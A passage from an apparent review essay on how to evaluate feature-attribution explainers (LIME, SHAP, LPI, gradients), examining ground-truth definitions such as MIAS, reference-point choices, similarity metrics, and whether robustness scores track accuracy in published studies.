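| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | |
| T-SHAP (Window) | | 0.424 | |
| T-SHAP (ROI) | | 0.386 | |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer does well across all three kinds of data. They suggest that Kernel SHAP did badly on time series because it treated every time step as a separate feature, and perhaps because they gave it only a small set of reference data.

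The silhouette results depend heavily on the metric. LIME had the lowest similarity but came first on both of the other measures. One of these measures how well an explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. A random explanation scores 0.5, while LIME scored 0.932 and Gradient scored 0.500. LIME and Kernel SHAP divided the picture into segments before scoring it, which helped them separate the bird from the background, but they were much worse at identifying which part of the bird mattered.

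The way the true scores are constructed almost guarantees Gradient's high result of 0.980 on tabular data. Gradient scores each feature by the size of the output's slope. The true score is the change in output over a step of 0.01, which is very nearly the slope times 0.01. The two lists therefore have almost the same proportions, and the result mainly confirms that a small difference approximates a derivative.

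The other explainers may have scored lower because they measure a different quantity. For simplicity, suppose we explain the sum of sines directly at the instance x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1, x₃ = 0.1. The three terms are 0.494, 0.039 and 0.020, so x₁ supplies most of the total. Exact Shapley values and exact Integrated Gradients, measured from an input of zeros, would both equal these three numbers. But the sine curve is almost flat at 0.9, and the slopes are 0.123, 0.388 and 0.194, so x₁ is the least important feature if we measure importance by the effect of a small step. If we scale both lists to add up to 1, their similarity is only 0.28, even though both are correct.

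The same issue makes it hard to compare the columns of the table. Gradient fell from 0.980 on tabular data to 0.378 on silhouettes, a drop that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute partly to the lower complexity of tabular data. But the intervention also changed from a tiny step to the removal of a whole part. A slope predicts the effect of a tiny step much better than the effect of deleting a wing, so the score could have fallen even if the two models had been equally complex.

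### The claim to the first local truth for tabular data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say their construction is, to the best of their knowledge, the first faithful local ground truth for tabular data. They argue that most earlier methods supply only a global truth and that others depend on a particular kind of explainer. For example, they write that the approach Amiri, Weber and colleagues take in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods* assumes that LIME's explanations are correct. They also criticize Guidotti's 2021 method because it uses rule-based classifiers instead of trained models and only suits explainers that need only inputs and outputs.

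Their review doesn't discuss MIAS, the contributions that Rahnama and colleagues read from the formulas of additive models. These contributions are local because they depend on the instance's values, and they describe the trained model and apply to tabular data. Rahnama and colleagues published them in 2023, and their preprint used the same idea in 2021. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* also compared explanations with the contributions of trained additive models in 2023. The claim to be first is wrong unless "faithful" has some narrower meaning.

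MIAS needs a model whose formula splits into one term per feature, while the 2026 method works on any model trained on the grid, including an ordinary neural network. It would be safer to claim only that the 2026 method may well be the first to provide local ground truth for tabular data by combining synthetic inputs with an unrestricted trained model.

On the simplest models, though, it is less local than MIAS. In the logistic regression from the earlier sections, the log odds are 3a + 2b + c. Lowering each feature separately by the same small step reduces the log odds in the proportions 3, 2 and 1 for every instance, so the supposedly local truth is just the list of weights. Akhavan Rahnama rejects those weights as a global explanation, and for the instance used in those sections, ranking the features by weight gives the opposite order from MIAS.

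## Which contributions count as the true ones

Comparing an explanation with a ground truth only makes sense if there is one correct list of contributions. Nobody can read that list from a black box. Even when we know a model's whole formula, we can calculate the contributions from it in several reasonable ways, and the results can differ completely.

### Three lists from one formula

In the logistic regression from the earlier sections, the log odds are 3a + 2b + c. The features average 0, 0 and 4.5, and the instance has a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5. Three definitions of a contribution give these lists:

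| Definition | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Weight times value | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Weight times distance from the average | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Ranking by weight puts a first, ranking by weight times value puts c first, and ranking by weight times distance puts b first. All three rankings follow exactly from the formula and the averages, so sampling noise and off-distribution inputs don't explain the differences.

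Researchers use all three. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark whose code takes a logistic regression's weights as the truth, so an explainer that reports the gradient of the log odds automatically gets a perfect score. Akhavan Rahnama and his co-authors take their ground truth, MIAS, from the model's formula as weight times value.

Weight times distance is what SHAP calculates if it represents missing features by their averages. Each feature in SHAP's random order then switches from its average to its actual value when it arrives. In a weighted sum, feature j's arrival changes the output by

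wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

whichever features are already present. The change is the same in every order, so it is also the average over all orders.

The definitions measure different changes in the log odds. A weight is the change if the feature rises by one unit. Weight times value is the change if the feature goes from 0 to its actual value, and weight times distance is the change if it goes from its average to its actual value. The last two differ only in their reference point. The weight-times-value total of 12 is how far the instance's log odds are above those of an instance with only zeros, and the weight-times-distance total of 7.5 is how far they are above those of an average instance.

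Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive explanation needs a reference point, whether or not anyone states it. Common choices include zeros, the population average and samples from the training data. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

Akhavan Rahnama fairly objects that the weights are only a global explanation. But this is no reason to prefer MIAS to weight times distance, since both depend on the instance.

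Choosing the average as the reference still doesn't determine the true contributions if features are correlated. Suppose the model has a fourth feature, d, which always equals a and has a weight of 0. One version of SHAP replaces missing features regardless of the others. It measures how the formula uses d, so it gives d a score of 0. Another version uses the expected output given the features already present. It measures how much knowing d helps predict the output, and since d is as informative as a, they split the 3 and get 1.5 each. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

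### Moving a feature's zero point

Weight times value depends on where a feature's scale starts, although the model's predictions don't. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.1 for temperature. At 20 degrees Celsius, temperature contributes 2. In kelvins, the same temperature is 293.15 and contributes about 29.3. Lowering the intercept by about 27.3 keeps every prediction the same.

In general, for any shift s,

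wx = w(x − s) + ws

The last term is a constant, so it can move into the intercept. In the running example, measuring c from its average of 4.5 reduces its contribution from 5 to 0.5 and moves it from first place to last.

We can shift each feature by a different amount, so the products of weight and value for a given instance can be any numbers we like. To get (1, 0, 9) in the example, we measure a from 2/3, b from 2 and c from −4. The intercept becomes 2, and the log odds are still 12.

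Moving a feature's zero point doesn't affect the difference between two instances, because the shift cancels. It therefore doesn't affect weight times distance, which compares an instance with an average one. Changing the units changes the weights but not weight times distance. However, weight times distance does depend on the data. If c averaged 1 instead of 4.5, its contribution would rise from 0.5 to 4 without any change to the model.

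This makes it hard to defend the claim by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues that their scores are the "only" decomposition the model uses. Suppose one program calculates the log odds as 3a + 2b + c, and another as 3a + 2b + (c − 4.5) + 4.5. The programs return the same output for every input but add different terms, so MIAS ranks c first for one and last for the other. LIME, SHAP and LPI use only the outputs, so apart from sampling noise they must give both programs the same explanation. Their inability to match MIAS on both programs is therefore not a fault in the explainers.

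Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance, a principle that rules this out by requiring models that compute the same function to get the same explanation. A defender of MIAS could reject the principle because the two programs add different numbers, and someone debugging the code may want to see them. Weight times value is also sensible when zero has a natural meaning, as it does for the number of payments a borrower has missed. It is harder to justify for a temperature or a calendar year.

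### What deletion measures in an additive model

Weight times distance is also exactly what the simplest removal measure records. If the output is a sum with one term per feature, replacing feature j with its average leaves every other term alone. The output changes by the difference between feature j's old term and its new one:

wⱼxⱼ − wⱼ(average of xⱼ) = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

In a logistic regression, the change in log odds from deleting a single feature is exactly that feature's true contribution, under one definition. The same experiment could count as a ground-truth measure if the experimenter had written down the formula first.

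This is why deletion gives its worst possible score to an explanation that, like MIAS, ranks c first. The explanation fails because deletion and MIAS use different reference points, even though the explainer and the model both worked perfectly.

When deletion removes several features at once, it can score explanations wrongly even by its own definition, because contributions with opposite signs cancel. In another instance, a = 1, b = −2 and c = 5. Weight times distance gives 3, −4 and 0.5, so a and b are the two most important features. Removing both changes the log odds by only 1. Removing c with either of them changes the log odds by 3.5, so an explanation that wrongly includes c gets a better score.

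For naive Bayes, deletion and MIAS can agree. If a feature has the same standard deviation σ in both classes, its MIAS simplifies to

((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) × (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are its averages in the two classes. This is a weight times the distance from the midpoint between the class averages. If the classes are equally common, the midpoint is also the feature's overall average, and deletion gives the same number. The method that measures contributions from zero in logistic regression therefore measures them from somewhere else in naive Bayes, although both count as the terms of the model's formula.

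### The 2x₀ − x₁ example again

Akhavan Rahnama and his co-authors object to removing features partly because a feature whose value equals its average gets no importance by default. In their 2x₀ − x₁ example, removing the second feature seemed to make no difference for most instances.

Suppose the model learned log odds of exactly 2x₀ − x₁, and x₁ averages 2. For an instance with x₁ = 2, removal gives x₁ a score of 0 and MIAS gives it −2. The 0 is correct if we want to know how this instance differs from an average one, since its x₁ is the same. Recording x₁ as its distance above 2 would change the MIAS score to 0 as well, without changing the model's predictions.

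MIAS also has a default of its own, at a value of 0, and it affects more than one-hot encoded categories. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues illustrate their method with a logistic regression trained on the logical AND of two inputs, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Both weights are 0.422, and for the inputs 1 and 0 the MIAS are 0.422 and 0. But the second input is the whole reason that AND returns 0 here. If each input averages 0.5, weight times distance gives 0.211 and −0.211, which at least shows that the second input lowered the output. (The printed model didn't learn AND, since its intercept of 0.69 gives a probability of about 0.67 or more for every input.)

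Few instances lie exactly at the average, so being there can't explain why the second feature seemed unimportant for most instances in the 2x₀ − x₁ experiment. The more likely reason is still that the experimenters recorded changes in probability instead of log odds.

### Preprocessing changes the answer key

If the zero point matters as much as the algebra implies, rescaling the data should change how accurate the explainers seem. The 2021 preprint by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested this on its 20 datasets with three kinds of preprocessing:

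- Standardization puts a feature's zero at its average.
- Min-max scaling runs from 0 to 1, which puts the zero at the feature's lowest value.
- Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the range of the middle half of the data, which puts the zero at the median.

These were the average rank correlations with MIAS:

| Model and preprocessing | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standardized | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.55 |
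| Logistic regression, min-max | 0.15 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression, robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes, standardized | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes, min-max | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes, robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

For logistic regression, which explainer scores best depends on the preprocessing. LPI leads on standardized data, and SHAP leads by a wide margin under the other two kinds of preprocessing. The models barely changed, since test accuracy changed by at most 0.035 on any dataset. Some of that change probably comes from the penalty on large weights, which affects features differently depending on their scale. Without a penalty, a logistic regression could learn the same probabilities under all three kinds of preprocessing, but MIAS would still differ because the zero points differ.

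Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the explainers may make hidden assumptions about how features are distributed. They leave open why preprocessing matters for only one class of model. The naive Bayes formula gives a simple answer. Apart from a ratio of the two standard deviations, a feature's term depends only on

(x − μ₀)/σ₀ and (x − μ₁)/σ₁

Moving the zero point shifts x and both class averages equally, so the differences stay the same. Changing the units multiplies the differences and the standard deviations by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The true scores for naive Bayes therefore don't depend on the preprocessing, whereas those for logistic regression do. The naive Bayes models' test accuracy was identical under all three kinds of preprocessing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

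This doesn't explain why SHAP fell short of 1 on the five two-class datasets with only standardized numerical features, where weight times value and weight times distance are the same. SHAP's scores under the other kinds of preprocessing offer a clue:

| SHAP on logistic regression | Standardized | Min-max | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.898 | 0.708 | 0.924 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.833 | 0.665 | 0.977 |
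| Haberman | 0.377 | 0.36 | 0.961 |
| Pima Indians | 0.856 | 0.554 | 0.985 |
| Spambase | 0.244 | 0.883 | 0.967 |

With robust scaling, SHAP scored above 0.92 on all five. We would expect this if the experimenters had used medians to represent missing features, because robust scaling sets the median to zero. The preprint doesn't state what reference data SHAP used, so this is an inference, but it fits the odd results well. Spambase mostly records how often particular words occur in emails. Most emails lack most of those words, so the median is usually also the lowest value, which would explain why SHAP did well there with min-max scaling too. Haberman's count of affected lymph nodes is small for most patients and large for a few, so its average is well above its median.

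If this is right, SHAP's 0.377 on Haberman mostly measures the gap between the average and the median, and is very weak evidence about how accurate SHAP is.

It is unclear why LPI did not reach 1 on the same standardized data. The code may have averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their signs, which would give a positive score even to a feature at its average. It is also unclear why LIME's scores changed on naive Bayes. On Spambase, LIME scored −0.259 with standardized data and 0.795 with min-max scaling, which accounts for more than half of the rise in its average. The true scores should have been the same under both scalings, so LIME's explanations must have changed.

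### The choice of similarity metric

Even when everyone agrees on the true list, they still need a way to measure how close an explanation is to it. Besides rank correlation, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues consider cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the scores, and Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the lists. A smaller Euclidean distance means a closer match.

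They illustrate the choice with a true list of (0.32, 0.2, 0.42) and two explanations, (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). The first explanation scores better on all three metrics. Its rank correlation is 1 and the second's is −1, the cosine similarities are 0.99 and 0.82, and the Euclidean distances are 0.18 and 0.33. The 2024 article, which reuses the example, wrongly states that the second scores better on cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. The preprint prints the distances as 0.179 and 0.28 and calls them similarities, which may explain the mistake, since a larger similarity would be better.

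The metrics really can disagree, though. Suppose the true list is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01):

| Explanation | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.014 |
| (0.90, 0.10, 0.05) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The first explanation is almost exactly right but swaps two features that are practically tied. The second greatly exaggerates one feature and nearly ignores another that matters just as much, but it puts all the features in the right order. The second does better on rank correlation, and the first does much better on the other two metrics. The first seems better for most purposes, and the second would be better only if someone needed just the top feature.

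Spearman's rank correlation drops by the same amount whether an explanation swaps the two most important features or the two least important. This undercuts one of the reasons Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues give for using rank correlation, which is that mistakes about highly important features should count more than mistakes about modestly important ones.

They acknowledge that a dataset with many unimportant features may lower every explainer's score, because the order of those features is practically random. For example, if an explanation ranks the five important features out of 20 perfectly and the other 15 at random, its expected rank correlation is only 0.58. With five important features out of 40, it is 0.33. Both are well below the 0.7 expected of an accurate explainer in the 2024 article, although the explanation's only errors are in the order of unimportant features.

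The preprint dismisses this worry because at least one explainer usually averaged above 0.4 on each dataset. But the calculation shows that unimportant features can still have a serious effect when the score is 0.4.

The metric also changes the preprint's winner. On standardized data, LPI was the most accurate explainer by rank correlation for both kinds of model, while LIME was the most accurate by the other two metrics. (Two of the preprint's tables swap the labels for cosine and Euclidean similarity, but LIME leads on both.)

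### Letting the use decide

Shanklin and colleagues attribute disagreements like these to the requirement of faithfulness itself, which they consider incomplete. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of scores doesn't specify one. People can read it as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the few features that matter.

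To make the missing choices visible, Shanklin and colleagues break each measure into three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures this way. Comprehensiveness, for example, makes one comparison, with the selected features deleted, and rates an explanation higher when the output drops more. Infidelity makes many comparisons and rates an explanation higher when its scores correctly predict each change in the output. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the two measures test different claims, so neither is a flawed attempt to measure what the other does. Whoever uses an explanation has to justify testing one claim instead of another.

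The three lists from the logistic regression fit this account well. But the earlier algebra also shows that any list of three numbers is correct for that instance relative to *some* reference point, so stating the reference point isn't enough without a reason for choosing it.

In their main case, the notice to rejected credit applicants, the official interpretation of the law requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. It doesn't require a particular method, but it gives two examples. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. For a linear scorecard, both methods multiply each factor's weight by the applicant's distance from the average, and they differ only in which average they use.

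Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for more complex models. It groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide among them the difference between the applicant's log odds of default and those of an approved reference applicant. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues examine the procedure's choice of reference applicant and its treatment of factors that interact.

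They argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is supposed to show applicants where they fell short. One of the official examples also uses such a reference. The bank's procedure allows this choice, but its published illustration uses a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

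Suppose 3a + 2b + c in the running example is the log odds of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 0. The average applicant has log odds of 4.5 and would also be refused, so comparing someone with the average can't explain a refusal. An applicant with a = 0, b = 0 and c = −0.5 would narrowly be approved. Measured from that applicant, the contributions are 3, 4 and 5.5, and the main reason for the refusal changes from b to c.

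Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, though neither has an effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

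Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty of 4 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither factor would get any credit for a penalty they cause together. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases, and conclude that the legal setting leaves the choice open.

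The best objection to their position is that it partly assumes its conclusion. They allow a measure to use the model only through its outputs on the original and altered inputs. Every measure that meets this condition tests explanations against outputs, so it isn't surprising that the remaining differences look like details. They mention a rival view, on which an explanation is faithful if it describes the model's internal computation, but their framework excludes it from the start. MIAS is a standard of that kind, since it can distinguish two programs whose outputs never differ. Defenders of MIAS could fairly reply that the dispute is about what accuracy means, which facts about credit notices can't settle.

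Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the measures they consider, so the objection doesn't refute it. Their approach can probably also be extended to cover the rival view. A programmer looking for a bug needs to know which numbers the program adds, but that information is no use to a refused applicant, because moving a constant from one term to another doesn't change the decision or what the applicant could do about it. An explanation's intended use can therefore also help to choose between internal and output-based standards. But the example of the interacting factors shows that even a well-defined use, with a legal text and official guidance, may be compatible with more than one definition. A lender could then choose whichever definition makes its notices look best.

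## Whether robust explanations are also accurate

Robustness measures would be much more useful if the explanations that did well on them were also the most accurate. Researchers can only check this on models whose feature contributions they know, or have agreed to treat as known. On such a model, they can score the same explanations by perturbing the input and by comparing them with the truth. Very few studies have done this, and some of the agreement they report between the two scores comes from how they define the truth.

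### Three explainers scored both ways

In their 2021 preprint, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues scored LIME, SHAP and LPI both ways on 20 classification datasets. Their truth was MIAS, the terms of the model's own formula, and accuracy was the rank correlation with it. For deletion they replaced the five top-ranked features with baseline values, and for preservation they replaced all the others. Both scores record the change in the predicted probability. For stability they estimated a local Lipschitz constant from three noisy copies of each instance. These were the averages:

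| Model and score | Better if | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, rank correlation | high | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression, deletion | high | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.122 |
| Logistic regression, preservation | low | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.033 |
| Logistic regression, Lipschitz constant | low | 2.17 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| Naive Bayes, rank correlation | high | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
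| Naive Bayes, deletion | high | 0.096 | 0.117 | 0.257 |
| Naive Bayes, preservation | low | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.061 |
| Naive Bayes, Lipschitz constant | low | 2.621 | 0.441 | 0.896 |

LPI has the best average rank correlation and the best average removal scores for both models, so the most accurate explainer also does best on removal. SHAP is the most stable explainer but the least accurate.

LIME is by far the least stable, but it is the most accurate by cosine and Euclidean similarity. The preprint mixes up the labels of these two metrics. For logistic regression, LIME averages 0.702 on one of them, against 0.646 for LPI and 0.598 for SHAP. On the other, LIME averages 0.397, only 0.003 higher than LPI.

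Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy are "orthogonal" and that researchers should study them separately. If "orthogonal" means that the two scores are unrelated, three averages can't support the claim. LIME's results suggest that a method can have one without the other, while LPI's suggest that the two go together. The averages could also hide a strong relationship between individual explanations. For example, LIME might be inaccurate on the same instances where it is unstable and still have a good average. Checking this would require correlating the two scores across instances, which the preprint doesn't do.

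The stability test is also strange because it doesn't measure stability under small changes. The experimenters standardized the numerical features and then drew the noise from a standard normal distribution, so a typical disturbance was a full standard deviation, about as large as the ordinary difference between two instances.

Some of the stability results follow from the algebra of logistic regression. For each feature, weight times value and weight times distance from the average differ only by a constant, so exact SHAP and LPI explanations change by the same amount as MIAS, apart from signs. All three should therefore have the same Lipschitz constant. SHAP's 0.172 and LPI's 0.191 are close, as expected, although the two explainers differ much more in accuracy.

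The weights of a logistic regression don't change between instances, so LIME's 2.17 needs another explanation. Random sampling probably accounts for some of it. LIME's software can also sort numerical values into bins before it fits its regression, and a score may then jump when the noise moves a value into another bin. The preprint doesn't state whether the experimenters left this option on.

### Comparing the explainers on each dataset

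The preprint's appendix gives the scores for each dataset, which allow a better test than the averages do. On every dataset, we can take each pair of explainers and ask whether the robustness score favors the one with the higher rank correlation. If robustness and accuracy are unrelated, it should do so about half the time. Leaving out ties, the published scores give these counts:

| Robustness score | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
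|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 25 of 50 | 21 of 44 |
| Preservation | 23 of 47 | 14 of 33 |
| Lipschitz constant | 28 of 60 | 25 of 54 |

Overall, the explainer with the better robustness score was also the more accurate one in 136 of 288 comparisons, or 47%, which is about what chance would produce. This result supports "orthogonal" better than anything in the preprint's own argument, though it still uses averages over instances and only three explainers.

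Explanations can be similarly stable but differ widely in accuracy. For naive Bayes on the HR dataset, SHAP and LPI both had a Lipschitz constant of 0 to three decimal places, but their rank correlations with the ground truth were 0.275 for SHAP and 0.675 for LPI.

Deletion's failure is more surprising because the usual dispute about definitions mostly doesn't apply. When the baseline value is the average, deletion and MIAS measure the same thing for a standardized numerical feature in a logistic regression, so they should agree about which features matter.

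They probably disagree partly because deletion with a fixed number of features ignores the features' order. Suppose a model has ten features, and an explanation picks the right top five but reverses the order within both the top five and the bottom five. Its deletion and preservation scores are the same as those of a perfect explanation, but its rank correlation is only 0.52. The experimenters also recorded changes in probability instead of log odds, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel when several features are removed together.

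The data also seem to contain mistakes. Haberman has only three features, so removing the top five should remove all of them and give all three explainers the same deletion score. But the published scores for Haberman differ, while those for Pima Indians, which has eight features, are identical. Perhaps the two datasets are swapped in the tables. Swapping them back changes each of the counts above by at most two.

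LPI's average deletion score for naive Bayes also depends heavily on two datasets, Haberman and Hattrick. Its scores there are 1.7 and 1.31, although a probability can't change by more than 1. Without these datasets, LPI's average falls from 0.257 to 0.119, only slightly ahead of LIME at 0.101 and SHAP at 0.096. The two datasets also account for over two thirds of LPI's average Lipschitz constant for naive Bayes.

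### The 2024 results

In its 2024 article, the group dropped the Lipschitz constant and kept deletion and preservation. It removed an increasing percentage of the features, rather than exactly five, and computed the area under the resulting curve. This is an improvement because the order of the features now affects the score.

For linear regression, SHAP had the best average removal scores and was the most accurate explainer. For logistic regression, LPI had the best removal scores, while LIME was the most accurate. For naive Bayes, SHAP was the most accurate and had the best removal scores except on preservation, where LPI led. On average, then, removal scores and accuracy agree fairly well for two of the three kinds of model. The disagreement on logistic regression means little, since LIME's small lead over LPI in accuracy wasn't significant.

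The article concludes, more modestly than the preprint, that the most robust explanations are not necessarily the most accurate, and vice versa. Its counterexamples are enough to establish this. On Delta A, a regression dataset, LIME was the most accurate, but SHAP had the best preservation score and LPI had the best deletion score. With naive Bayes on HR, Insurance, Iris and Loan, all three explainers had equal removal scores but differed in accuracy.

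These examples show that a removal score can fail to identify the most accurate explainer, but not how often it fails. The article again doesn't correlate the two scores across instances, although the researchers had both for each instance.

### Testing the measures on perfect and random explanations

Another approach is to test the measure itself on explanations whose quality is already known. In 2024, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this for max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, which are the largest and average changes in an explanation under small disturbances. They had already tested fidelity metrics in a similar way. Hedström and colleagues had earlier checked ten measures, including max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz constant, against conditions that a good measure should meet. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, that study was inconclusive about stability.

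To obtain perfect explanations, they used a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. They trained it on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles over textured backgrounds. The tree had to predict a number that a formula calculated from the count of each shape in the image. It had 64,337 nodes and a mean absolute error of 0.033 on 2,000 further images.

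To explain a prediction, they followed the image's path through the tree. Each question on the path concerns one pixel, and that pixel's score is the amount by which the question made the groups of training images more uniform. If a pixel comes up several times, its scores are added. The explanations were perfect in the sense that they contained only pixels the tree had used, but the size of each score still depends on how the score is defined.

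These explanations scored 0.000 on both measures, the best possible result. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count this as a pass, but it is weak evidence that the measures detect accuracy. An explanation read from the tree's path can't change unless the disturbance sends the image down a different path. If the path stays the same, an explanation with all the scores on it reversed would be just as stable but badly wrong. If the path had changed, a perfect explanation would have changed too, so a score above 0 wouldn't have shown that the measure was faulty.

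The other test replaced the explanations with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected a score of 1, meaning no stability. Instead, max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010, which both indicate nearly perfect stability. The researchers conclude that the measures are unreliable.

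That conclusion is doubtful because the results don't fit the formulas. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* points out that neither measure has an upper limit of 1. Two independent lists of n standard normal numbers are typically about √(2n) apart, which is roughly 14 for an image with only 100 pixels. Max-sensitivity is supposed to be that distance, so a score of 0.011 is far too small.

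Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say the way the measures select nearby inputs hides the instability. But selecting different inputs wouldn't bring independent random explanations closer together. More likely, the software rescaled the explanations or the distances, or used nearly the same random numbers each time. The problem seems to lie somewhere in the calculation, but not necessarily in the definition of max-sensitivity.

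### A larger comparison without known contributions

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) covers much more data. It compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on several kinds of model and 32 datasets from a curated collection, ranging from 748 to 76,000 instances. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output.

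The study uses average sensitivity, max-sensitivity, two removal measures, and a measure of how widely an explanation spreads importance across the features. For the sensitivity measures, the experimenters perturbed each instance 20 times. They separated the instances that every model classified correctly from those that every model got wrong. Explanation quality did not always correlate with the models' predictive performance, and the complexity of the datasets and the distribution of their features seemed to matter more.

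"Quality" here means the scores on these five measures. None of them compares an explanation with known contributions, although the experimenters could have calculated those contributions for one of the models, a logistic regression. So the study can show whether robustness varies with a model's performance, but not whether robust explanations are accurate.

The choice of explainers also makes the removal scores hard to interpret. Faithfulness Estimate, one of the removal measures, measures how well an explanation's scores match the changes in the prediction when features are changed. Feature Ablation computes its scores in almost the same way. If both replace features one at a time with the same baseline values, Feature Ablation must do extremely well, whether or not we accept those changes in the prediction as the features' true contributions.

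### When a removal measure does track the truth

OpenXAI, the 2022 benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, contains the clearest agreement between a robustness measure and a known truth. It scores six explainers and a random baseline on a logistic regression for each of eight datasets, one of them synthetic. Its removal measures are the two prediction gaps, which add noise to features instead of replacing them. On up to 1,000 test instances of the synthetic data, the averages were:

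| Explainer | Rank correlation with truth | Gap, important features (high is better) | Gap, unimportant features (low is better) | Relative output stability, log (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.090 | −0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 11.25 |
| LIME | 0.973 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 12.17 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.895 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 2.82 |
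| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 11.69 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.122 | 12.34 |

Both prediction gaps put the explainers in almost the same order as the truth does. But OpenXAI's truth is the list of the model's weights, so the gradient's perfect score is true by construction. (The synthetic data has ten clusters, each with its own set of relevant features, and a single list of weights can't match all ten. The score of 1.000 only makes sense if the experimenters compared the gradients with the weights and not with the rule behind the data.)

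The prediction gaps also favor the weights by construction. OpenXAI adds noise with the same standard deviation, 0.1, to every continuous feature. Noise in feature j changes the log odds by its weight times the noise, and the average size of that change is

0.1 × √(2/π) × |wⱼ| ≈ 0.08 × |wⱼ|

In the model 3a + 2b + c, this gives 0.24 for a, 0.16 for b and 0.08 for c, whatever their values are in the instance. Converting to probability doesn't change the order. So the gap is largest when an explanation puts the features with the largest weights first. OpenXAI also defines importance by weight, so the same explanation counts as accurate there.

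The agreement disappears if we take MIAS as the truth instead. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so for logistic regression it ranks the features as MIAS does and gets a rank correlation of 1. The plain gradient gets 0.895, since rank correlation is symmetric. But the gap on important features would still be 0.096 for the gradient and 0.086 for Gradient × Input, so the less accurate explanation would now score better on that measure. The reversal would be much larger on HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans, where the two explanations have a rank correlation of only 0.291 and the gaps are 0.076 for the gradient and 0.046 for Gradient × Input.

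Even when the model's weights are treated as the true explanation, the prediction gap is a coarse measure. On the synthetic data, LIME ties with the perfect explanations on this measure, although its rank agreement (the share of top-ranked features that are correct and in exactly the right position) is only 0.433. On Adult Income, LIME's gap on important features is 0.126, slightly better than the 0.124 for the weights themselves.

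A more serious failure occurs on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 60 features after one-hot encoding. SHAP's rank correlation with the weights is −0.001, no better than random, but its gap on important features is 0.026, the same as for the weights themselves, which are a perfect explanation. Of the two gaps, only the one on unimportant features differs, at 0.040 for SHAP and 0.035 for the weights.

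OpenXAI's stability scores are much less informative about accuracy. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both match the weights perfectly, but their relative output stability scores are −0.70 and 11.25, respectively. The scores are logarithms, so SmoothGrad counts as more than 100,000 times less stable. Gradient × Input is less accurate than SmoothGrad and LIME but far more stable than either.

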